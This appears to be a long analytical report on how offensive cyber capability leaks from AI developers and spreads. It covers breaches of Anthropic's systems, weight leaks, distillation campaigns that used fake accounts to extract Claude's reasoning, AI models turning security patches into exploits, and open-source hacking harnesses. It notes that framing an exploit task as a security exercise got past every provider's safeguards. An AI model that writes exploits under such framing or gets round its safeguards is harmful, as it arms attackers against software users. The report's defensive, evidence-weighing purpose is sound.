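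The software that AI companies use to run their own offices has the same weakness. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how, in October, AI agents run by outside researchers from Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The researchers got into some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access that day. It also said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

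If Anthropic's account is complete, that suggests the company keeps its model weights well apart from its office systems. But meeting notes and Slack messages can contain the kind of background knowledge that the Discord group is said to have taken from Mercor's files, so an intruder can still get something useful without reaching the weights.

### Theft by staff

An employee of an AI developer can take more than an outsider with a borrowed login can. In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential technical documents over about a year from May 2022, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

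Ding's documents could help a rival build a data centre for training AI, but they would not help anyone break into a computer. The case matters here because he copied them using the ordinary access his job gave him, and Google did not discover the copying until months after he had finished. Peter Williams also had permission to use the network he stole from.

There is no confirmed public case of an employee stealing the weights of a restricted model. One reason may be that weights are harder to take than documents. A leading model's weights probably fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, and few employees need a copy to do their jobs, so a developer can limit who has access and watch for large transfers. A careful thief could still move the files slowly, or work for the cloud host instead of the developer.

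Another reason may be secrecy. Publishing stolen weights reveals the leak, while a government that had stolen them would try to keep the theft secret. It could run the model on its own machines for years without the developer seeing any of the prompts.

### Leaks by approved recipients

Weights have leaked after a developer shared them with researchers. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights for anyone to download, and a link spread on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not get the weights back. That July Meta itself released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the leak mostly made such weights public a few months sooner.

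A smaller case followed in January 2024, when a compressed copy of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer identify who leaked a model, and may deter some people from leaking, but it doesn't stop the use of copies already in circulation.

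Neither Meta's LLaMA nor Mistral's model was much use for hacking, and both companies had accepted more risk than a developer would with a model like Mythos. Anthropic let its partners use Mythos without giving them the weights. The Discord group still got in, but it could take far less, and Anthropic could switch off its access. If Anthropic had sent the weights to 40 companies, a leak through any one of them could have been permanent, as LLaMA's was.

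### Distillation through fake accounts and resellers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's saved answers, needs no help from an insider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals using the technique without permission.

In that February post, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against people linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). According to the Taiwanese report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), Anthropic told two US senators that the operators had used about 25,000 fake accounts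 to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

That works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might have with Claude. An account used at that rate would not look suspicious by itself, so the developer has to find what thousands of accounts have in common, such as how they pay or what they ask.

By September, Anthropic's count had risen again, to nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so some exchanges may appear in both totals.

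Much of the effort went into getting Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is valuable for training because the second model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary, but the campaigns' operators found ways to get more of it from the model.

Some methods do not require the distiller to have accounts. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. They also passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Closing accounts does not stop resellers from selling transcripts they already have.

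In September 2026 the US government made similar accusations against six firms in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests on to American models and hide the requests' origin. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

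The agencies and Anthropic broadly agree, and Anthropic can see its own traffic. But outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. In their advisory, the agencies also say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was out. They list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, though OpenAI gives away that model's weights. These problems look more like careless drafting than signs that the main charge is false, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

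The published numbers do not establish that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much data a firm collected. Measuring how much its model improved would require comparing it with the same model trained without that data, which only the firm could do.

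What counts as wrongdoing is also disputed. Fortune (2026), covering the February accusations, raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The clearest breaches are of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China, along with the stolen credit cards and access keys that ClawBeat mentions. Some of the trade is legal under American export rules. 台灣產經新聞網, for example, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it bans direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its services from permitted countries. Alibaba has sued over its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties, but that dispute is separate from Anthropic's complaint.

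The agencies advise American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers to make the data less useful. But at 26 exchanges a day, a fake account can look a lot like a real customer, and if a developer suspects the wrong account, a real customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

### What each route yields

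| Route | What the recipient gets | Can the developer end it? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's or vendor's access | Use of the whole model | Yes, once it notices; saved answers remain | Mythos Preview: reported in detail, with the access itself not confirmed by Anthropic |
| A breach of a supplier's files | Information about training and working practices | No | Mercor confirmed a breach; its customers' losses are unconfirmed |
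| Theft of secrets by staff | Designs, code and methods | No | Ding's conviction |
| Theft of a restricted model's weights | The whole model, permanently | No | No confirmed case |
| A leak of weights by an approved recipient | The whole model, permanently | No | LLaMA and the Mistral model, neither of them a hacking model |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, in another model | It can stop the collection but can't recall the copy | Anthropic and US agencies report large campaigns; nobody has measured how much ability passed across |

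Access is probably worth the most to someone who wants to break into a system this month. The user gets the model's full ability without owning expensive hardware, and keeps any exploits the model has written. Stolen weights would be worth more over several years, especially to a state that can afford to run them and wants to keep its prompts private.

Distillation gives a weaker and less predictable result. The second model learns mainly from the answers its owner collected, so it can miss abilities that the prompts didn't cover. If the original model refuses to write exploits, the second model learns nothing about writing them from those refusals. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI list for DeepSeek and Moonshot include software engineering, mathematics and carrying out tasks as an agent, but neither list includes hacking. Still, a model that is better at programming and long tasks is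 likely to be better at hacking too, and Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Distillation can also spread an ability to more people than a stolen login can. DeepSeek and Z.AI have published the weights of some of their models, so anyone who downloads them gets whatever those models gained from distillation. This can happen even if the firm that did the distilling has no interest in hacking.

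Restricting a model makes it much harder to distil. Thousands of fake accounts are no use when the developer approves each customer, and a small group that borrows access collects far less. Five people using Mythos for two weeks at the rate of the Alibaba-linked accounts would have saved fewer than 2,000 exchanges. They could have gathered far more by automating their requests, but they would have been easier to notice. A distiller would therefore do better to compromise a partner that already sends Mythos many requests and hide its own among them.

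## How quickly do attackers use published security research?

Attackers don't always need an insider or a thief, because researchers and software makers publish a lot about flaws. Some attacks follow within hours of publication, but it is much harder to establish how many would have happened without it.

### What each publication gives an attacker

A software maker that fixes a flaw usually publishes a patch and an advisory (a short notice about the flaw). Somebody may also publish a proof of concept. Each saves an attacker some work. For the hospital booking program that accepts a blank password, the advisory might mention only a serious flaw in the login page of versions before 4.2. An attacker who reads it knows which page to examine and which hospitals are worth trying, but still has to find the mistake.

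The patch narrows the search much further. An attacker who compares the code before and after the update, a technique called patch diffing, would see that the new version rejects an empty password and could guess that the old version accepts one. Real patches are usually harder to interpret. The attacker has to work out how to reach the changed lines and what control that would give them. If the maker keeps its source code secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled files instead.

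A proof of concept removes most of that work as well, because anyone can run the script and see whether it gets in. For a harder flaw, the published code may only crash the program, and the attacker still has to turn the crash into control. Even with a finished exploit, attackers have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*.

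A security fix sometimes becomes public before the advisory does. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so outsiders can see a fix before users can install it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, presumably to avoid drawing attention to them. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from publication to release was 19 days.

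### Attacks before and after disclosure

In a classic 2012 study, Bilge and Dumitras, of the security company Symantec, looked for zero-day attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They searched records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded, looking for malicious files that exploited known flaws. If such a file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day. Dumitras told eWeek that earlier researchers had tried to date zero-day attacks from the creation of public proofs of concept, which meant they weren't looking at real attacks.

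The search found 18 zero-days from 2008 to 2011, 11 of them previously undetected. Attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 ("by up to five orders of magnitude"), according to the researchers, quoted in The Register (2012).

Unlike most later comparisons, this one follows the same flaws before and after disclosure, so the rise can't be the result of researchers choosing to disclose the most attractive flaws. But "up to" refers to the most extreme case, and the starting numbers were probably tiny. If spies have used an exploit on five computers, even a modest criminal campaign afterwards will produce an enormous ratio. Some of the extra attacks may also have come from the original holders, who had good reason to use an exploit widely before a patch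 made it worthless. Where the advisory, patch and code came out close together, the data can't separate their effects.

### How soon does the first attack come?

The most quoted figures on speed come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which tracks the average time from a patch to the first known attack. That average was 63 days for 2018 to 2019, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, and 32 days for 2021 to 2022, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. It was 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. In Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the 2025 figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

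That may well be right, but it is weak evidence about how attackers use published research. An attacker who strikes before the patch can't have learned of the flaw from the patch. The average counts zero-days as negative numbers and n-days as positive ones, so it falls when zero-days make up more of the sample. Suppose attackers first use six flaws 20 days before their patches and four flaws 30 days after. The average is zero. If the split is seven and three instead, the average is −5 days, although no attacker has become faster. Better detection also lowers the average. If investigators studying 100 flaws find that one attack began 312 days earlier than they had thought, the average drops by about three days.

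The earlier part of the decline seems to be more than a change in the share of zero-days. They made up 61% of the sample in 2020 to early 2021 and 62% in 2021 to 2022, so Mandiant's researchers concluded that the time between disclosure and exploitation was shrinking. The share rose to 70% in 2023, or 97 of 138 exploited flaws, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* attributes the rise partly to greater use of zero-days and partly to better detection of them.

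Mandiant's 5-day average for 2023 leaves out 15 flaws with unusually long delays. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* puts the average at 47 days with those included. That is longer than the 32 days in Mandiant's previous edition, though that edition may have left out some outliers too.

Mandiant's 2023 data on n-days, flaws that attackers first used after the patch, are better evidence that attackers have learned to use disclosures faster. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, CPO Magazine reports. Only two went unused for more than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years. However, the data cover 41 flaws, and some of the dates are estimates because victims often disclose only the month or quarter of an attack.

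VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, has a larger and more recent sample. It measures time from the appearance of a flaw's CVE record, which is its numbered entry in the main public catalogue. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the median time from that record to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The percentages below come from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

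| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE record | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| 2–4 years after | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 13% | 11% |

About 38% of the flaws were attacked within a month in both periods. The median seems to have fallen mainly because VulnCheck added fewer old flaws, not because attackers exploited new ones sooner. The share attacked by the first day has no steady trend either. It was 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), rose in 2025 and then fell back. The CVE record is also an imperfect starting point, as Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. If a vendor's advisory comes out a few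 days before the record, an attacker who learned of the flaw from the advisory can appear to have had a zero-day.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter delay, and no trend, in CISA's list of exploited flaws. The median time from CVE record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days, which excludes the old flaws that raise VulnCheck's median to 80 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median time to CISA listing of 5 days, but a mean of 28.5 days because a few late attacks raise it.

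In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August, the security company CrowdStrike said that from January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation it saw of flaws with public proof-of-concept code took place within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups that CrowdStrike links to China attacked one web application flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure. After the disclosure of another flaw, React2Shell, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days.

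SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that previous editions of the report counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while this one also counts automated attacks. This makes the figure hard to compare with earlier years. Automated attacks are presumably among the fastest, since a criminal who already scans the internet for weak systems can add a new exploit to the scanner in minutes.

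Attackers ignore most published exploit code, and CrowdStrike's sample leaves out all the code they ignored. The 88% is therefore not the chance that a newly published proof of concept will be used in an attack. VulnCheck's *Real World Exploit Report* (2026) counts more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. VulnCheck added only about 420 flaws with 2025 numbers to its list of exploited flaws that year. Even if all 420 had public exploit code, attackers were known to have exploited only about 4% of the flaws that had it. Attackers will exploit some of the rest later, and some of the code was AI-generated and didn't work.

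### Does published code cause the attacks?

An attack that comes soon after a proof of concept is published may have little to do with the published code. A flaw that gives remote control of a popular product is valuable to both researchers and attackers, so researchers rush to publish an exploit while attackers rush to write their own. The attack can also come first and prompt the publication, since researchers like to explain flaws that are in the news.

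A convincing study would compare similar flaws whose exploit code came out at different times for unrelated reasons, such as conference dates. Such evidence is scarce, and the closest is probably Mandiant's 2023 analysis, which found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of its use in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The lack of correlation in such a small and varied sample doesn't rule out an effect, but it is some evidence against the idea that attackers generally wait for researchers to publish.

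Some criminals don't wait for exploit code to be published. VulnCheck (2026) found that about a third of the flaws ransomware gangs were known to have exploited in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs must have written those exploits themselves or got them privately. The attacks in CrowdStrike's data bunch together soon after exploit code is published. This could be because attackers copy the code, or because the code comes out soon after the flaw is disclosed, when interest in the flaw is highest anyway.

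Published code probably affects how many attackers use a flaw more than when the first attack happens. The first attacker is often a skilled group that can work from a patch or already knew about the flaw. People who need finished code attack later, and time to exploit misses them because it measures only the time until the first attack. A study of published code would therefore do better to count attacks or attackers, as Bilge and Dumitras did for disclosure as a whole.

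### AI models that turn disclosures into exploits

AI models can now do much of the work of turning a disclosure into an exploit, though early results varied. *FORGE* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best agents exploited only 13% when given a description. The two tests used different flaws and agents, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models got worse.

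*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents that rebuilds the vulnerable program and then tries to exploit it. It succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws. Many of its failures came from practical problems rather than from misunderstanding the flaw. It couldn't set up the program in 110 cases, and it ran out of time or money in 198. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three leading agents on 80 web flaws and found a similar pattern. The agents did well on simple code libraries but consistently failed on services that had several components and required a login.

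Several of the 2026 experiments started from patches. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced flaws in the Linux kernel for a few dollars each. The two experiments that followed required working attacks, which go beyond triggering a flaw.

| Experiment | What the model started from | Result | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | CVE entries | 51% of 841 flaws reproduced | $2.77 per flaw |
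| *Patch-to-PoC*, Linux kernel | Patches | 47 flaws reproduced in one configuration, 56 in another | $4–5 per attempt; successes took 12–19 minutes on average |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Changes to the source code | 14 of 18 flaws triggered, 8 exploited | First exploit in under an hour, all 8 in about 12 hours |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Compiled files and Microsoft's advisories | 18 of 21 flaws triggered, 8 exploited | $2,200 to trigger 18; $15,700 for the 8 exploits |

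Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a shell and a text editor but no internet access. For Firefox, they removed the maintainers' test from each patch, since it could have shown the model how to trigger the flaw. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file on the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards switched off. The best of them, Opus 4.8, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones.

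The tests were somewhat easier than real attacks. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, so a real attack would have to combine each one with other exploits. The Windows flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, so an attacker would first need to get that limited access another way. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. That conclusion is probably too strong, because their own team set up the tests and had already built the Firefox tools in earlier work with Mozilla.

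Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Microsoft bases its ratings on what human attackers are likely to manage, so a company that uses them to decide which patches to install first may postpone patches for flaws that a model can exploit.

Mythos Preview was a restricted model, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried a similar test with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI had released in August. GLM 5.3 attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public on each release day (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer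 and send it to the attacker. It succeeded every time, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The researchers allowed it 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

The researchers told GLM 5.3 to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable version, then let it work without further guidance. It picked out the security fixes, although Mozilla had labelled them as ordinary changes. No provider's safeguards stopped it, including Z.AI's. The researchers had framed the task as a security exercise, and any attacker could do the same.

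However, the $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. Their attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second, undisclosed flaw that the model found itself. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder for a while. GLM 5.3 failed to compromise Google's Chrome browser, although the team spent about another $100,000 on it. The team warns that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

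An AI model can write several exploits for the same flaw. The security researcher Sean Heelan had systems built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 attack one flaw in a JavaScript interpreter under different sets of protections. Together they wrote more than 40 exploits, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*. A defender who can recognise the exploit a researcher published might not recognise the others.

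### What if withholding the code no longer withholds the exploit?

Researchers who keep a proof of concept private hope that attackers will take a long time to write their own. This used to be reasonable, since attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days in a 2020 Mandiant analysis cited by Xiao and colleagues. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit in a day or two for one or two thousand dollars, withholding the code delays attackers much less, and defenders still can't use it to check that a patch works.

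Withholding exploit code can still be useful. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows ones, and those may be the cases in which a published exploit would help attackers most. People who would never set up an agent and pay for its attempts could also use a free script. The benefit of withholding code now depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit, which a researcher could test by giving a model the patch and seeing how far it gets.

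For the easier flaws, the risk depends on how long the fix is public before users have it. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them together. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects because they rely on outsiders to review changes. Closed-source software is vulnerable too, since Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits from compiled files.

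Users also have to install the update. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Many organisations are far slower. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations completely fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. CISA now recommends patching some flaws within three days, such as those attackers are already using. Hospitals and factories often can't do this, because their equipment has fixed maintenance windows or gets its updates only from the manufacturer.

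Models may eventually make published research less important to attackers. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that its cyber model had found, confirmed and written patches for 948 Linux flaws in one run, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, roughly the cost of using GLM 5.3 to attack one version of Firefox with the help of published fixes. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI could spread its costs over a huge run. But if finding a new flaw becomes about as cheap as exploiting a published one, attackers will have less need to read patches. For now, an attacker with a weaker model would probably still spend less by starting from a patch.

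None of this has yet shown up clearly in the attack data. Lbath and colleagues found that public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Attack times have not changed, which they suggest may be because defenders have kept up with a larger number of more severe flaws. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using these models at scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogues don't record.

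The timing favours the second explanation. VulnCheck's figures end in June and those on CISA's list end in mid-July, before GLM 5.3 came out in August. Mythos Preview was available earlier, but not to the public. The median time to a CISA listing is also already so short that it can hardly fall much further. If models make exploits easier to produce, the effect may appear first in the number of flaws that attackers use. So far that number has not kept pace with disclosure. The flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the CVE records published in the same period, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

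## What happens when offensive tools are released as open source?

Security testers publish complete attack tools as well as proofs of concept for single flaws. A complete tool can contain many exploits and carry out the later steps of an attack, such as collecting passwords and controlling the hacked computers, so no single patch disables it.

Testers share the work of building offensive tools because attackers' techniques change too fast for one small team to follow. Publishing a tool also lets defenders practise against the technique it uses and gives newcomers something to learn from. Criminals and states can download the same tool.

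### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, is a free collection of exploits with a common system for running them. It included a version of EternalBlue within weeks of the Shadow Brokers' release in 2017. Mimikatz, which the French programmer Benjamin Delpy published in 2011, extracts passwords and other login data from a Windows computer's memory.

Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling hacked computers, has been on sale since 2012. Its source code is closed and its maker screens buyers, but criminals use cracked copies with the licence checks removed. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malicious software in 2020. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122, together about a quarter of the total.

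That count is six years old, measures servers rather than attacks, and is biased towards tools whose servers are easy to recognise from outside. Even so, it found more servers for Cobalt Strike, a commercial product with screened buyers, than for a free tool, so closed code and customer checks did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals.

Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, had a legal remedy that open-source developers lack. In 2023 a US court allowed Fortra and Microsoft to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, partly on copyright grounds. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The developers of Metasploit could not bring a similar case because they let anyone copy it.

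Attackers still use the older tools alongside AI. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used commercial AI models to plan the attacks and write scripts, but used Metasploit's remote-control program and Mimikatz to take password databases from victims' networks. AWS warns that finding these tools on a network does not prove an intrusion, because security testers use them too.

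### What Litvak found in malware

Security researchers had argued for years, with little data, about publishing attack tools. In 2020 Paul Litvak, of the Israeli security company Intezer, set out to measure how widely attackers used the published tools.

Incident reports miss much of attackers' use of open-source tools. Many open projects are libraries, pieces of code that a programmer builds into a larger tool. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) explains that security companies rarely report these libraries because they are hard to spot inside a finished malicious file, especially after the attacker has removed identifying text.

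Litvak therefore searched for the code itself. The same source code produces different machine code depending on the compiler and its settings, so Litvak wrote a program that compiled dozens of libraries in many configurations and searched Intezer's malware database for the resulting patterns (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, the study checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that researchers had already linked to particular groups. Litvak added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports, for a total of 109, although some press coverage gave 129.

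The most popular projects were remote-access tools and libraries for memory injection, which runs malicious code inside another program's memory. Both criminals and states used them. Traces of one injection library appeared in malware from Trickbot, a criminal operation, and Lazarus, a North Korean group.

The least skilled users copied code without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that revealed its origin. More capable criminals customised the tools. The most sophisticated groups, many of them state-backed, built open-source components into their own software or used whole frameworks in subtle ways.

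Litvak also went through thousands of reports dating back to 2015 and found a steady rise in references to open-source attack tools. Use of the tools may have risen more slowly, since security companies probably published more reports over the period and became better at recognising the tools.

The study is good evidence that a wide range of attackers use open-source tools. It can't show how many attacks would have failed without them, because that depends on what the attackers would have done instead.

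### Do open tools help attackers more than defenders?

Opponents of publication argue that free tools save attackers from having to develop their own, and that shared tools make attackers harder to identify. Litvak gave The Daily Swig the example of Turla, a group that researchers link to Russia. According to Litvak, Turla had used Metasploit for the first stage of its intrusions for two years. If an attempt failed, the group could withdraw and leave only traces of a tool that anyone might have used.

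Supporters reply that open tools let defenders test their own systems and learn to detect new techniques. Shared code can also expose attackers. In June 2020, Intezer found many almost undetected samples of Lazarus's tools by searching for an open memory-injection library the group had used.

A shared tool can make an attack easier to detect but harder to attribute. That helps a hospital, which mainly needs to know that somebody is in its network, more than a government considering sanctions, which needs to know who the attacker was.

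Supporters also say that capable attackers would build their own tools anyway. This is probably true of most state agencies, but Litvak points out that open tools save even these agencies resources that they can spend on other parts of an operation. Less skilled gangs may have no realistic way to build a replacement, so publication can give them an ability they did not have.

The case for publishing seems strongest for demonstrations of new techniques, which defenders can study and which give an attacker only part of what an attack requires. It is weaker for polished remote-access tools. Litvak told The Daily Swig that such tools "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion" and doubted that they were very beneficial.

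AsyncRAT's developer released it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in 2019, and attackers adopted it and produced variants. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) found that the Chinese company Cyberspike had repackaged AsyncRAT with plugins such as Mimikatz and sold the result as a product for security testers.

Litvak acknowledged that hard data on the benefits of open tools were missing. Such data are difficult to collect because when a well-trained defender prevents an attack, there is usually no malware sample to count.

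### HexStrike-AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI

Since 2025, developers have also released agent harnesses built for hacking, which connect an AI model to existing security tools. Three of them have reportedly been misused, though some of these reports are much better supported than others.

| Harness | Released | First report of hostile use | Evidence in that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 23 July 2025 | September 2025 | Copies on a malware-scanning site; no named victim |
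| HexStrike-AI | About August 2025 | September 2025 | Claims on criminal forums |
| CyberStrikeAI | 8 November 2025 | About March 2026 | The tool was running on a known attacker's server |

The evidence of misuse is weakest for Villager, which uses DeepSeek's models to run standard testing tools. Regalado and Rousseau, who work for the security company Straiker, counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and wrote that the tool's presence on VirusTotal confirmed its use "in the wild". But anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal for scanning, including a researcher or a cautious tester, and download counts include automated copying. The Hacker News (2025) described the risk as one of future misuse, which fits the evidence better.

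Some of Villager's features look suspicious. It runs its tools in temporary environments that erase their logs after 24 hours, whereas a legitimate tester normally needs records for the client. This is a reason to doubt the developers' intentions, but not proof that anyone has attacked a victim with the tool.

The early reports about HexStrike-AI relied on criminals' own statements. According to The Hacker News (2025), forum users claimed to have used it to exploit three flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed the week before. Press Portal's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that some also offered lists of vulnerable systems for sale. Those sales gave them a reason to exaggerate. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws, so attacks on it don't prove that HexStrike-AI worked.

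The timing is also unclear. The security company Check Point wrote that attackers were trying to use HexStrike-AI "within hours of its release", but Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* says it had been on GitHub for about a month. Check Point may have meant a newer version, or the hours after Citrix disclosed the flaws. The claim that HexStrike-AI cuts exploitation time from days to under ten minutes also came from the criminals.

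Much stronger evidence appeared in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked group using HexStrike and another harness, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike mapped the targets' systems, switching between tools on its own, while Strix looked for flaws and checked them. Google does not say whether the group breached either target.

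CyberStrikeAI is directly linked to a real campaign, the FortiGate attacks. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found the tool's name in the response from a server that Amazon had already tied to the attacker, and internet traffic records showed the same server contacting FortiGate devices. The attacker had the tool running, but nobody has shown which break-ins it contributed to. The Hacker News (2026) went further than this evidence when it reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". AWS's account does not mention the tool and attributes the break-ins to weak passwords and exposed login pages.

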